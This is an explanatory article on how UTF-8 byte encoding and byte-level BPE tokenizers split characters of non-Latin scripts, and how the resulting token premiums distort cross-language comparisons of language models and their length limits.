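# How Splitting Characters into Byte Tokens Distorts Comparisons of Language Models Across Writing Systems

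## How text becomes bytes and then tokens

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step, the model computes how probable every entry is as the next token. In English, most tokens are words or pieces of words. Most current models use tokenizers that build their vocabularies from bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text. A letter outside the basic Latin alphabet takes up two, three or four bytes, so a tokenizer can split a Hindi letter or a Chinese character into pieces that represent nothing on their own.

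People who compare a model's performance across languages often count tokens, limit answers to a set number of tokens, or average a score over tokens. If a Hindi sentence takes more tokens than its English translation, all of these methods treat the two differently, however good the model's Hindi is.

### Code points, visible characters and bytes

Unicode is a standard that assigns numbers, called code points, to the characters of nearly all the world's writing systems. A code point is usually written as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal (base sixteen, with the digits 0 to 9 and A to F). For example, the Latin capital A is U+0041, and the Hindi letter अ, a short a, is U+0905.

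A single character on the screen may consist of several code points. The Unicode Consortium (2025), in its annex on text segmentation, gives the example of क्षि ("kshi") in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, Marathi and Nepali. The computer stores it as four code points: the letter ka, a sign that suppresses its vowel, the letter ssa and a vowel sign. The Korean syllable 각 can be stored as either one code point or three, and it looks the same either way. A character count is therefore ambiguous unless its author specifies whether it counts code points or the characters readers see.

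To store code points, nearly all web pages and most software use an encoding called UTF-8. The internet standard that defines it, by Yergeau (2003), *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, makes the number of bytes depend on the size of the code point's number:

| Bytes | Code points | Bit pattern | What falls in the range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+0000 to U+007F | 0xxxxxxx | Unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation | A = 41 |
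| 2 | U+0080 to U+07FF | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | Most accented Latin letters; Greek, Cyrillic, Armenian, Hebrew, Arabic | д = D0 B4 |
| 3 | U+0800 to U+FFFF | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | Devanagari, Tamil, Thai, Burmese; Korean, Japanese and most Chinese characters | अ = E0 A4 85 |
| 4 | U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | Most emoji, rarer Chinese characters | 𣎴 ("tree stump") = F0 A3 8E B4 |

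English has the one-byte range because UTF-8 keeps ASCII, the older American character code, unchanged.

The x's in the table hold the binary digits of the code point's number. For अ, that number is 0905 in hexadecimal, or 0000100100000101 in binary. Splitting these sixteen digits into groups of four, six and six (0000, 100100, 000101) and placing them in the three-byte pattern gives 11100000 10100100 10000101. In hexadecimal, which uses two digits per byte, the three bytes are E0 A4 85.

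In this layout, every byte after a character's first begins with the bits 10, so it has only 64 possible values. Neighbouring code points usually share their leading bytes. For example, all the Devanagari code points from U+0900 to U+093F begin with E0 A4, and the rest of that block begins with E0 A5.

### Merging bytes into tokens

A tokenizer could stop here and make every byte a token. *Neural Machine Translation without Embeddings* (2020) does this, with a vocabulary of 256 entries. However, using bytes as tokens makes sequences longer. The Russian phrase "Будь здоров." has twelve characters, counting the space and the full stop, but 22 bytes. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) note in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that computation in the attention layers of a transformer, the dominant design for language models, grows with the square of the sequence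 length.

Most tokenizers shorten the sequence with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that Philip Gage published in 1994. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words into smaller units. Their version starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary entry, and repeats this for a chosen number of merges, which is the only setting.

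In multilingual text, starting from characters uses up vocabulary entries on rare ones, since Chinese and Japanese alone have thousands of characters. Wang, Cho and Gu (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation with Byte-Level Subwords*, therefore applied the same procedure to bytes. In their translation experiments, this byte-level BPE performed comparably to ordinary BPE while using a vocabulary one-eighth the size. It can also represent any character, because all text is stored as bytes and the vocabulary includes all 256 byte values from the start. OpenAI's GPT-2 used byte-level BPE in 2019, and many later models did the same.

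A toy corpus of nineteen words shows what happens to a minority script. It contains "the" nine times, "then" four times, "hen" three times, and the Hindi words अब ("now"), घर ("house") and कल ("yesterday" or "tomorrow") once each. As in the procedure of Sennrich and colleagues, pairs do not cross word boundaries. Slashes separate tokens, and the limit is five merges.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "then" becomes | अब becomes |
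|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | t / h / e / n | E0 / A4 / 85 / E0 / A4 / AC |
| 1 | h + e | 16 | t / he / n | no change |
| 2 | t + he | 13 | the / n | no change |
| 3 | E0 + A4 | 6 | no change | E0 A4 / 85 / E0 A4 / AC |
| 4 | the + n | 4 | then | no change |
| 5 | he + n | 3 | no change | no change |

All three English words are now single tokens, while each Hindi word takes four. The third merge joined E0 and A4 because all six Hindi letters in the corpus begin with those two bytes, so their counts add up. After that, each letter needs its own merge to become a single token. The pair that would complete अ, E0 A4 + 85, occurs only once, as does the pair for each of the other letters. In a real corpus that is mostly English, thousands of English pairs are more frequent than such a pair, and the tokenizer can reach its merge limit before merging it.

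Character splitting occurs when the tokenizer encodes one code point as two or more tokens, none of which is a character by itself. A code point of *n* bytes needs *n* − 1 merges to become one token, so an unaccented Latin letter needs none and a Devanagari letter needs two. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that the number of bytes in a character affects how likely a tokenizer is to split it, but they did not test this. Frequency also matters, since in a mostly Hindi corpus the same procedure would merge the bytes of common Hindi letters into single tokens early.

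BPE also merges bytes without regard to where letters begin and end. In अब, the pair 85 + E0 A4, which joins the last byte of one letter to the first two bytes of the next, is as frequent as the pair that would complete अ. With a larger budget, BPE could just as well merge the pair that crosses the boundary, and real vocabularies do contain tokens that join part of one letter to part of the next.

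To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the recorded merges in the order it learned them, as Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) describe in their survey *Between words and characters*. The letter म (E0 A4 AE) does not appear in the toy corpus, but the toy tokenizer can still encode it as two tokens, E0 A4 / AE.

### Byte fallback

Some tokenizers use bytes only for characters missing from their vocabulary. In this byte-fallback design, every ordinary token consists of whole characters, and an extra set of single-byte tokens encodes the missing ones. Firestone and colleagues give the example of an Old Church Slavonic word in which the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 keeps the ordinary letters whole and splits only the letter ꙮ, which is found in a single fifteenth-century manuscript, into EA / 99 / AE. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) use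 the Chinese character 中 ("middle"), which becomes E4 / B8 / AD when the vocabulary lacks it.

Under byte fallback, a three-byte letter becomes either one token or three. It never becomes two, as अ does in the toy example, and no token combines part of one letter with part of the next. Byte fallback splits only characters outside the vocabulary, and each of those becomes as many tokens as it has bytes.

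According to Firestone and colleagues, OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen models, Llama 3 and OLMo use byte-level tokenizers, while Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma use byte fallback. Designs can differ within a model family, as Llama's did between its second and third generations. It is unclear which design gives the better model, and Firestone and colleagues knew of no experiment that had compared the two.

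### Worked examples from older tokenizers

The best-documented cases of character splitting come from two old OpenAI tokenizers, GPT-2's from 2019 and cl100k_base, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 used in 2023. These cases illustrate the mechanism well, but they aren't evidence of how a 2026 model splits the same characters, so evaluators have to check each tokenizer.

The cl100k_base tokenizer splits the three bytes of अ into two tokens, E0 A4 and 85, as in the toy corpus. Firestone and colleagues show this split in the opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे ("I praise Agni"), which has four visible characters, nine code points and 27 bytes. The tokenizer encodes those bytes as twelve tokens. In अ, ग and ळ, E0 A4 is one token and the last byte is another.

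Two of the tokens cross a boundary between code points. One contains the vowel-suppressing sign (E0 A5 8D) and the first two bytes of the next letter, न. The other contains the vowel sign ि and the first two bytes of म. The vowel signs ी and े each have their own token. Both are very common in Hindi, which is presumably why their bytes were merged early enough to form whole tokens.

In the extreme case, a tokenizer uses a separate token for each byte of a character. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-2's tokenizer does this with the Japanese kanji 言 ("to say"), splitting it into three tokens for the bytes E8, A8 and 80. The same vocabulary has a single token for ゼウス, the Greek god Zeus, and another for サーティワン, the Japanese name of the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins. Merges depend on how often byte sequences appear in the text the tokenizer's builders collected, and that text can be odd.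 Under cl100k_base, more than 65% of kanji still took three tokens.

Shan, a language of Myanmar, fared worst in their comparison. One Shan word for "you" consists of a consonant and three marks, which makes four code points and twelve bytes. Under cl100k_base it takes nine tokens, against one for the English word:

| Code point | Tokens |
|---|---|
| U+1019, the consonant ma | E1 80 / 99 |
| U+1082, a mark used in Shan | E1 / 82 / 82 |
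| U+103A, a vowel-suppressing mark | E1 80 / BA |
| U+1038, a tone mark | E1 80 / B8 |

As in the toy corpus, the tokenizer merged only the frequent byte pair. The bytes E1 80 begin all the basic letters of the Burmese script, so that pair was common enough to merge. The bytes E1 82 begin a range with extra letters for Shan, and that pair was too rare. The word takes many tokens both because it contains four code points and because the tokenizer splits every one of them.

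### Words cut into whole letters

A tokenizer can produce a high token count without splitting characters, by cutting words into whole letters or short runs of letters. Petrov and colleagues show an older OpenAI tokenizer cutting the common Arabic word لماذا ("why") into five tokens, one for each letter, because its vocabulary lacks longer pieces of the word. In their Bulgarian example, защо (also "why"), the tokenizer keeps а and о whole but splits з and щ into two bytes each, producing six tokens for four letters.

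Decoding each token separately shows whether the extra tokens come from split characters or from missing merges between letters. If every token yields readable text, no character has been split, and the cause is missing merges.

Cyrillic text now takes extra tokens largely because tokenizers have too few merges for it. Firestone and colleagues ran the first words of a Serbian poem, "Град градила" ("The city was built"), through the tokenizer of Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. The result was Г / рад / г / рад / ила, with the space attached to the second г and no letter split. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) reports that all modern tokenizer vocabularies contain the Cyrillic letters but have too few of the longer merges. In six current tokenizers, Ukrainian still took 1.68 to 2.21 times as many tokens per word as English. These figures compare separate Ukrainian and English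 text collections, so they are not token premiums, which compare a text with its own translation. They do show that keeping letters whole does not make token counts equal.

### What probability a model gives to a split character

A model does not score a sentence in one go. It gives a probability to each token in view of the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product. For tokens *t*₁ to *tₙ* after a context *c*, this is the chain rule:

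P(*t*₁, …, *tₙ* | *c*) = P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*tₙ* | *c*, *t*₁, …, *tₙ*₋₁)

Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so evaluators take logarithms. The surprisal of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

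The same holds inside a single letter. Under cl100k_base,

surprisal(अ) = −log₂ P(E0 A4 | *c*) − log₂ P(85 | *c*, E0 A4)

If the model gives E0 A4 a probability of 1/2 and then gives 85 a probability of 1/32, the letter अ takes 1 + 5 = 6 bits. If another model has a single token for अ and gives it a probability of 1/64, the total is also 6 bits. Splitting need not change the total, but it does change the number of tokens the total is divided by, so the average is 3 bits per token in the first case and 6 in the second.

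(The vocabulary would also allow other cuts, such as E0 / A4 / 85, and a model may give these a little probability too. Evaluators ordinarily score only the cut that the tokenizer produces.)

The information in a character is rarely spread evenly over its tokens. Often the later bytes are nearly certain once the first are known. Most emoji begin with F0 9F, so in an ordinary chat message a model that has just produced F0 can assign 9F a probability close to 1. After the first two bytes of a kanji, at most 64 characters remain possible, and the context usually rules out nearly all of them. In Hindi under cl100k_base, the last byte tends to carry most of the information, because so many Devanagari letters begin with the single token E0 A4 that it indicates little beyond the script.

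Even the last bytes of a rare character can be hard to predict. Moon and colleagues trained a small model (355 million parameters) on Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English, then gave it sentences that stopped partway through the bytes of a character outside its vocabulary. The model completed the character correctly in about 60% of trials. The test does not measure the surprisal of each byte, but a model that fails in about 40% of trials can hardly have been close to certain of the right bytes each time.

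## Measuring how many tokens each script costs

To compare a model's scores across languages, an evaluator first has to measure how many tokens the same content takes in each. This requires a parallel corpus, in which every sentence has a translation in every language. The usual choice is FLORES-200, a collection of English sentences with human translations into about 200 languages. The evaluator tokenizes each version and counts the tokens, which often takes only seconds because the language model does not have to run.

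Token counts have to come from the tested model's own tokenizer, since even successive versions of a model can have different tokenizers. Dobrovolskyi counted 2.82 tokens per Ukrainian word for Qwen 3 and 2.01 for its successor, Qwen 3.5.

### What to compute

The main measure is the token premium, the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number its translation takes in a reference language, usually English. Petrov and colleagues, who introduced it, show how GPT-4's tokenizer (cl100k_base) splits a greeting in three languages. The other measures follow from the same counts:

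| | English | Portuguese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Have a great day! | Tenha um ótimo dia! | Vi auguro una buona giornata! |
| Tokens | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Bytes | 17 | 20 | 29 |
| Words | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Token premium | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Byte premium | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| Fertility (tokens per word) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Bytes per token | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The byte premium is the same ratio as the token premium, but counted in UTF-8 bytes instead of tokens. It depends on the language and the encoding but not on the tokenizer, so it is the same for every model. Burmese has a byte premium of 3.51 and Shan has one of 3.94. Chinese has a low byte premium, even though most of its characters take three bytes, because each character carries a lot of meaning. Petrov and colleagues found that Burmese and Tibetan text takes over four times as many bytes as the same text in Chinese.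 If a model reads single bytes, its token premiums equal the byte premiums, so the same text still takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

The share of characters split is the proportion of characters that the tokenizer encodes as two or more partial tokens. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), an open-source library of tokenizer measures, divides by the number of multi-byte characters only, since a one-byte character cannot split. It also reports the share separately for two-, three- and four-byte characters. In the greetings, the only multi-byte character is ó, and the tokenizer keeps it whole, so the share is zero. The three extra Portuguese tokens and three of the four extra Italian tokens come from cutting words into groups of whole letters. The fourth extra Italian token is there because the Italian greeting has one more word.

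A Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, condenses the costs of all languages into one number. If *c*ᵢ is the average number of tokens per sentence in language *i*, *n* the number of languages and μ the mean of the *c*ᵢ, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ| / (2*n*²μ)

If every language takes the same number of tokens, G is 0. For three languages that take 30, 30 and 120 tokens per sentence, the differences add up to 360 (each pair counts twice), the mean is 60, and G is 360 / 1,080, or about 0.33.

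The Gini coefficient does not show which languages need more tokens, and a tokenizer can score well on it while using many tokens for nearly every language. Meister trained one tokenizer on English alone and another on English and five other widely used languages, then measured both on 31 languages. The English-only tokenizer had the lower Gini coefficient, 0.27 against 0.31, although it used more tokens per sentence, about 77 against 70. An evaluator should therefore report each language's premium and use the Gini coefficient only as a summary.

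Studies also differ in how they average token ratios. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) computes a ratio for each pair of sentences and takes the mean, while other studies divide the total token count in one language by the total in the other. Suppose that two English sentences take 5 and 50 tokens and their translations take 15 and 75. The mean of the ratios is 2.25, but the ratio of the totals is 1.64, because the first method gives the short sentence as much weight as the long one. On FLORES, whose sentences are of ordinary length, published figures agree closely. For Shan under GPT-4's tokenizer, Petrov and colleagues report 15.05, and Churchill and Skiena report 15.33.

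A premium well below 1 is often a sign that the tokenizer has lost some of the text. Churchill and Skiena give Chinese a premium of 0.29 under the tokenizer of T5, a Google model from 2019, and presume that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. But their inventory of that vocabulary lists only ten distinct three-byte characters. The tokenizer more likely replaced whole runs of Chinese with a single "unknown" token. Unknown tokens probably also explain why Shan appears to take half as many tokens as English (0.49) under the multilingual version of BERT, another Google model. Petrov and colleagues exclude any language in which a tokenizer maps more than 10% of the characters to unknown tokens.

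Decoding the tokens and comparing the result with the original text shows whether the tokenizer lost anything. Byte-level tokenizers usually pass this test, but three of the tokenizers that Meister trained on English lacked 32 of the 256 byte values and silently deleted those bytes from any text they encoded.

FLORES texts are all translated from English, and the quality of the translations may vary by language. If the evaluator's planned benchmark is also parallel, it is better to count tokens in its questions and answers than in FLORES.

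### Why fertility and bytes per token mislead

The Italian greeting takes the most tokens of the three, but two common measures can be misleading here. Portuguese seems to need more tokens than Italian when measured by fertility, and Italian looks almost as efficient as English when measured by bytes per token.

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, requires a definition of a word that works in every language, and linguists don't have one. Chinese does not put spaces between words. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites one Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". A tokenizer that split that word into six tokens would have poor fertility, even though English needs at least six tokens for the same content. Many languages also lack software that finds word boundaries. *Do All Languages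 Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts tokens per translated sentence.

Bytes per token fails because languages need different numbers of bytes for the same content. The measures are related as follows:

token premium = byte premium × (English bytes per token / the other language's bytes per token)

For Italian this is 1.71 × 3.4 / 3.2, or about 1.8. Comparing bytes per token alone leaves out the first factor. For example, the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 averages 9.3 bytes per token on Hindi, which is about three Devanagari code points, while the same number of bytes in English would be about nine letters.

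That Hindi figure comes from *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026), an open-source tool that measures tokenizers on two megabytes of text in each of 100 languages. The tool reports fertility per word for alphabetic scripts but per character for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and several others. As a result, Gemma 3's 0.37 tokens per Thai character can't be compared directly with the 1.3 tokens per English word of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model. Gubler warns that the figures are most reliable for comparing tokenizers within one language. They can show which of two models tokenizes Thai more efficiently, but not whether Thai takes more tokens than English.

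Dividing token counts by bytes can reverse the sign of a correlation. Meister trained language models with 29 different tokenizers and compared each tokenizer's Gini with its model's surprisal per byte on 215 languages. When the Gini counted tokens per translated sentence, higher inequality went with lower surprisal (a correlation of −0.58). When it counted tokens per byte, on web text without translations, the correlation was +0.38 and no longer statistically significant.

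### The gap in 2023

Petrov and colleagues compared 17 tokenizers on FLORES. Under the one that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used at the time, Arabic took 3.04 times as many tokens as English, Burmese 11.70 times and Shan 15.05 times. Portuguese, which needed the fewest tokens after English, still took 1.48 times as many. The ratios were higher for most languages under GPT-2's older tokenizer, including 4.40 for Arabic and 18.76 for Shan. For Santali, a language of eastern India, the ratio fell only from 12.86 under GPT-2's tokenizer to 12.80 under the newer one.

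The same study has evidence that these numbers reflect the priorities of the tokenizers' builders. With a tokenizer made for Chinese, English took 2.60 times as many tokens as Chinese. With the tokenizer of MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, Bengali took 1.01 times as many tokens as English, Tamil 1.06 times and Hindi 1.16 times, although all three scripts use three bytes per letter.

Ahia and colleagues grouped the FLORES languages by script and computed the average number of tokens per sentence under ChatGPT's tokenizer. Latin-script languages needed the fewest, followed closely by Cyrillic-script languages and Japanese. Languages with a script of their own, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many, so a prompt in Telugu often had no room for even one worked example. Latin-script languages with little text online needed fewer tokens than languages in other scripts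 with considerably more text, so the amount of available text did not explain the ranking.

### How far newer tokenizers have closed it

Since then the gap has narrowed a great deal for large languages, though not under every tokenizer. Churchill and Skiena measured ten tokenizers released from 2018 to 2024. Four of them give these premiums over English:

| Language | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Llama 3 (2024) | GPT-4o (2024) |
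|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Hebrew | 4.39 | 3.68 | 3.69 | 1.49 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 |
| Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

OpenAI doubled the vocabulary to about 200,000 entries between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Hindi went from needing 383% more tokens than English to 59% more. Hindi now takes about as many tokens as Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet. Smaller languages benefited less. Shan still takes eight times as many tokens as English, and Amharic, the most widely used official language of Ethiopia, takes 5.91 times as many.

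A model's release date is a poor guide to its premiums. Llama 3 came out in the same year as GPT-4o, but its Telugu premium is identical to GPT-4's. Meta built Llama 3's vocabulary by adding tokens to GPT-4's, and the additions evidently didn't lower the Telugu premium.

GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k, is still current, since Dobrovolskyi includes it in a 2026 comparison of production tokenizers. Ukrainian took 3.20 times as many tokens per word as English under GPT-4's old tokenizer. The ratio was 1.90 under o200k, 1.68 under Llama 4, 1.78 under Gemma 4, 1.92 under Qwen 3.5 and 2.21 under Grok. Every tokenizer encoded the same Ukrainian and English texts, so the fall from 3.20 is informative even though these ratios are not token premiums.

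Gubler's results allow a rough estimate of the Hindi premium for Gemma 3 (2025). GPT-2's tokenizer uses 5.5 times as many tokens as Gemma 3's for Hindi, but less than 1.1 times as many for English. Adjusting GPT-2's Hindi premium of 7.51 by these ratios gives 1.4 to 1.5 for Gemma 3, slightly lower than GPT-4o's premium. The estimate combines web text with FLORES, so an evaluator should use it only until a direct count is available.

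A larger vocabulary does not help every language equally. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has 164,000 entries in its vocabulary and used 42,000 different tokens on Gubler's Chinese sample, compared with 6,500 for GPT-2. But it averages only 3.19 bytes per token across all the languages, compared with 4.30 for Gemma 3.

### Do multi-byte letters cause the gap?

The encoding seems like an obvious cause of the differences in token counts. Letters encoded in more bytes need more merges to become single tokens, so languages that need more bytes for the same text should also need more tokens.

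Arnett and colleagues tested this by training about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on text in a single language so that languages did not compete with one another. In the main comparison, they used 300 megabytes of text and the same set of vocabulary sizes for every language, then counted tokens on FLORES. If bytes were the main cause, the languages with high byte premiums should still have needed the most tokens.

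Token counts still varied widely, but their relation to byte premiums was tiny and negative. An increase of one in the byte premium, roughly the difference between English and Greek, was associated with 3.7% fewer tokens. Latin-script languages needed significantly more tokens than Cyrillic ones, although Cyrillic letters take two bytes each. Cebuano, Luxembourgish and Maltese, which all use the Latin script, were among the seven languages with the highest counts at one or more vocabulary sizes.

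This only appears to conflict with an earlier experiment by Ahia and colleagues, who trained byte-level BPE tokenizers on translations of the same text, using one language per script and vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 entries. Token counts still differed at every vocabulary size, and Ahia and colleagues concluded that properties of the language or its script matter as well as the amount of training text. In both experiments, equal training text did not produce equal token counts. But with only one language per script, Ahia and colleagues could not separate the effect of the encoding from that of vocabulary or grammar, whereas Arnett and colleagues had enough languages to test byte premiums directly.

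What does predict the counts is only partly clear. With vocabularies of 65,536 entries, Arnett and colleagues found that three factors together explained 30% of the variation between languages:

- The overlap between the tokens of the training text and those of the test text explained 24% on its own. It is probably not a cause, since retraining the tokenizers of seven languages on parallel text changed token counts by only about 1% on average.
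- The average length of the tokens used on FLORES explained 17%, but this is close to restating the result, because longer tokens mean fewer of them.
- The proportion of spaces explained 16%.

Most tokenizers split text at every space before they learn any merges, so no token can span two words. One FLORES sentence, about a diagnostic tool from Stanford, has 44 space-separated words in Scottish Gaelic and 28 in Finnish. Such a tokenizer needs at least 44 tokens for the Gaelic version, however good its vocabulary. When Arnett and colleagues allowed merges across spaces, token counts fell and differed less between languages.

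In a multilingual model, all languages share one vocabulary, and the mix of training text largely decides how they divide it. Meister's experiments isolate this effect. Three of the tokenizers have the same algorithm, the same rules for cutting text and a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, and differ only in their training text. On 31 languages they gave these results:

| Training text | Gini | Multi-byte characters split | Tokens per sentence |
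|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.269 | 28.7% | 77 |
| English and 30 languages, weighted by amount of web text | 0.128 | 3.1% | 43 |
| English and 30 languages, with the 30 weighted equally | 0.050 | 1.5% | 38 |

The letters take the same number of bytes in all three rows, but the first tokenizer splits nineteen times as many of them as the last. Dobrovolskyi found a similar effect with a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of Ukrainian and English. On the same test words, that tokenizer produced 1.30 Ukrainian tokens for every English token, compared with 2.22 for o200k.

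The number of bytes per character may still matter when a script gets very few vocabulary entries. Dobrovolskyi found only 729 Cyrillic entries in GPT-4's old tokenizer and 1,194 in Qwen 3.5's, while the smallest vocabulary that Arnett and colleagues gave any language had 8,192. When a script has so few entries, the merges that assemble single letters take up a larger share of them. Ahia and colleagues found that small vocabularies hurt most scripts more than Latin. Arnett and colleagues still found a significant effect of bytes per character even after they allowed merges across spaces and tuned the vocabulary size for each language.

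This evidence suggests that multi-byte encoding puts a script at risk of a high token premium, and that the size of the premium depends on how many vocabulary entries the script receives. An evaluator cannot infer the premium from the number of bytes per letter. Hindi and Amharic letters both take three bytes, but under GPT-4o's tokenizer Hindi has a premium of 1.59 and Amharic one of 5.91.

### When the provider hides the tokenizer

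Some companies, including Anthropic, do not publish the tokenizers of their current models, but because they charge by the token, their programming interfaces report how many tokens each request used. Anthropic's can also count the tokens in a text without running the model. Dobrovolskyi used this count to measure 2.42 tokens per Ukrainian word for Claude 4.5 and 4.6, but gave no ratio to English because there was no public tokenizer to verify it. An evaluator can calculate a premium by sending both halves of a parallel corpus through the same interface.

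Reported counts can include tokens that the provider adds to format the request, which bring the measured premium closer to 1. Suppose a sentence takes 30 tokens in English and 90 in Hindi, and the provider adds 10 to each request. The reported counts are 40 and 100, which gives a premium of 2.5 instead of 3. Putting many sentences into each request makes the added tokens negligible. Input counts are also more reliable than output counts, because a reasoning model's output count may include hidden reasoning.

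An evaluator who has only a token count cannot compute the share of characters split, because the count does not show where each token begins and ends. Sometimes the evaluator can still tell that splitting occurred. If every character stayed whole, each token would contain at least one code point, so a text could not have more tokens than code points. The opening of the *Rigveda* has nine code points and takes twelve tokens under cl100k_base, so the tokenizer must have split some of them. A text with no more tokens than code points may also contain split characters, because long tokens elsewhere in the text can offset the extra tokens.

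More detailed probing can recover some of a tokenizer's rules. Meister used Claude's token counter to measure strings repeated many times, and to compare the count for two joined strings with the sum of their separate counts. If joining two strings saves tokens, the tokenizer must have merged something across the boundary. Meister used many such tests to approximate the rules Claude's tokenizer follows to split text before merging, and accepted a rule only when both kinds of test agreed and several Claude models gave the same result.

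A provider can change a hidden tokenizer when it releases a new model, so the evaluator should record the model version and date with every count and repeat the measurement for each new version.

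## Setting length limits that mean the same in every script

Many evaluations limit how many tokens a model may read or write. The same limit leaves less room for content in a language with a high token premium. If answers are limited to 512 tokens, an answer in a language with a premium of 3 can hold only as much content as about 171 English tokens (512 / 3). An answer that needs 300 tokens in English needs 900 in that language, so the software stops the model 57% of the way through. In a step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem, the final answer usually comes last, so the scorer finds no answer and gives zero, even if every step so far was right.

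Cutting a text off at a limit is usually called truncation. A limit binds if it changes what the model reads or writes. When a limit binds in one language but not in another, the scores for the two languages don't measure the same task.

### Six limits counted in tokens

In each example below, the text takes three times as many tokens as its English version.

| Limit | Example | Effect on the score |
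|---|---|---|
| Context window: the most tokens a model can process at once, prompt and answer together | A report of 4,000 English tokens takes 12,000 and exceeds a window of 8,192 | The item fails, or drops out and leaves an average over shorter items |
| Few-shot examples: worked examples in the prompt | 3,000 tokens hold ten English examples but only three translated ones | Lower, if the model learns from examples |
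| Document truncation | The software keeps the first 2,000 tokens, which is all of an English article but a third of its translation | Wrong answers about the missing part |
| Output cap | An answer of 300 English tokens takes 900 and stops at 512 | Zero if the final answer comes last |
| Reasoning budget: tokens for working on the problem before answering | Reasoning of 1,000 English tokens takes 3,000 and stops at 1,500 | A guess, or no answer |
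| Input limit of a judge model, which grades the answers | A judge that reads 4,000 tokens sees two English answers of 1,000 tokens in full, but only a third of the second translated one | The second answer looks incomplete and loses |

A judge model has its own tokenizer, so its premiums can differ from those of the tested model. An evaluator who counts tokens only for the tested model may not notice that the judge is reading incomplete answers. An output cap can also stop the model partway through a character's bytes, leaving a broken character at the end.

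### When examples do not fit in the prompt

*Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) counted how many worked examples fit into the short, 2,048-token context window of XGLM, an early multilingual model. The window always held the most examples when they were in English.

Two years later, ChatGPT's context window held 4,096 tokens. Ahia and colleagues tested the model on XLSum, a collection of news articles with summaries, and tried to add worked examples to each prompt. For most Telugu and Amharic articles, not even one example fit, so they could test these languages only without examples. In most other languages, ChatGPT's scores rose with more examples, and the researchers suspected that Telugu and Amharic would have gained too. However, examples did not help BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, on any of the tasks, so whether a shortage of them matters depends on the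 model.

The shortage also differed between scripts whose letters all take three bytes in UTF-8. *IndicGenBench* (2024) could fit far fewer examples in Oriya and Punjabi than in Hindi and Marathi.

Large models now have context windows long enough to remove most of this problem. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) used up to 1,000 examples per prompt to translate from English into ten languages with little training data, and translations kept improving as they added more. They describe the cost of such long prompts as the obstacle. Selecting relevant examples reduced that cost, since 50 selected examples worked about as well as 250 unselected ones.

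Short windows remain a problem in experiments with small models. *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (2025) limited prompts to 768 tokens, and some tests could not run because not even one example fit.

Even a long context window can hold little text in some languages. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, calculate that under GPT-4's tokenizer, 128,000 tokens of Shan hold as much content as about 8,500 tokens of English. Under GPT-4o's tokenizer, which needs 8.10 times as many tokens for Shan as for English, the figure is only about 16,000. Compact models, such as those that run on phones, often have small vocabularies, which make this problem worse. With a vocabulary of 16,000 entries, seven languages written in Tibetan, Burmese and two other scripts averaged 309 tokens per sentence, compared with 35 for English.

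### Long documents

Anyone building a benchmark for long documents has to decide what "equally long" means. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) inserted short sentences containing numbers into book text and asked models to find them. It tested 26 languages at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The accuracy gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 at 128,000.

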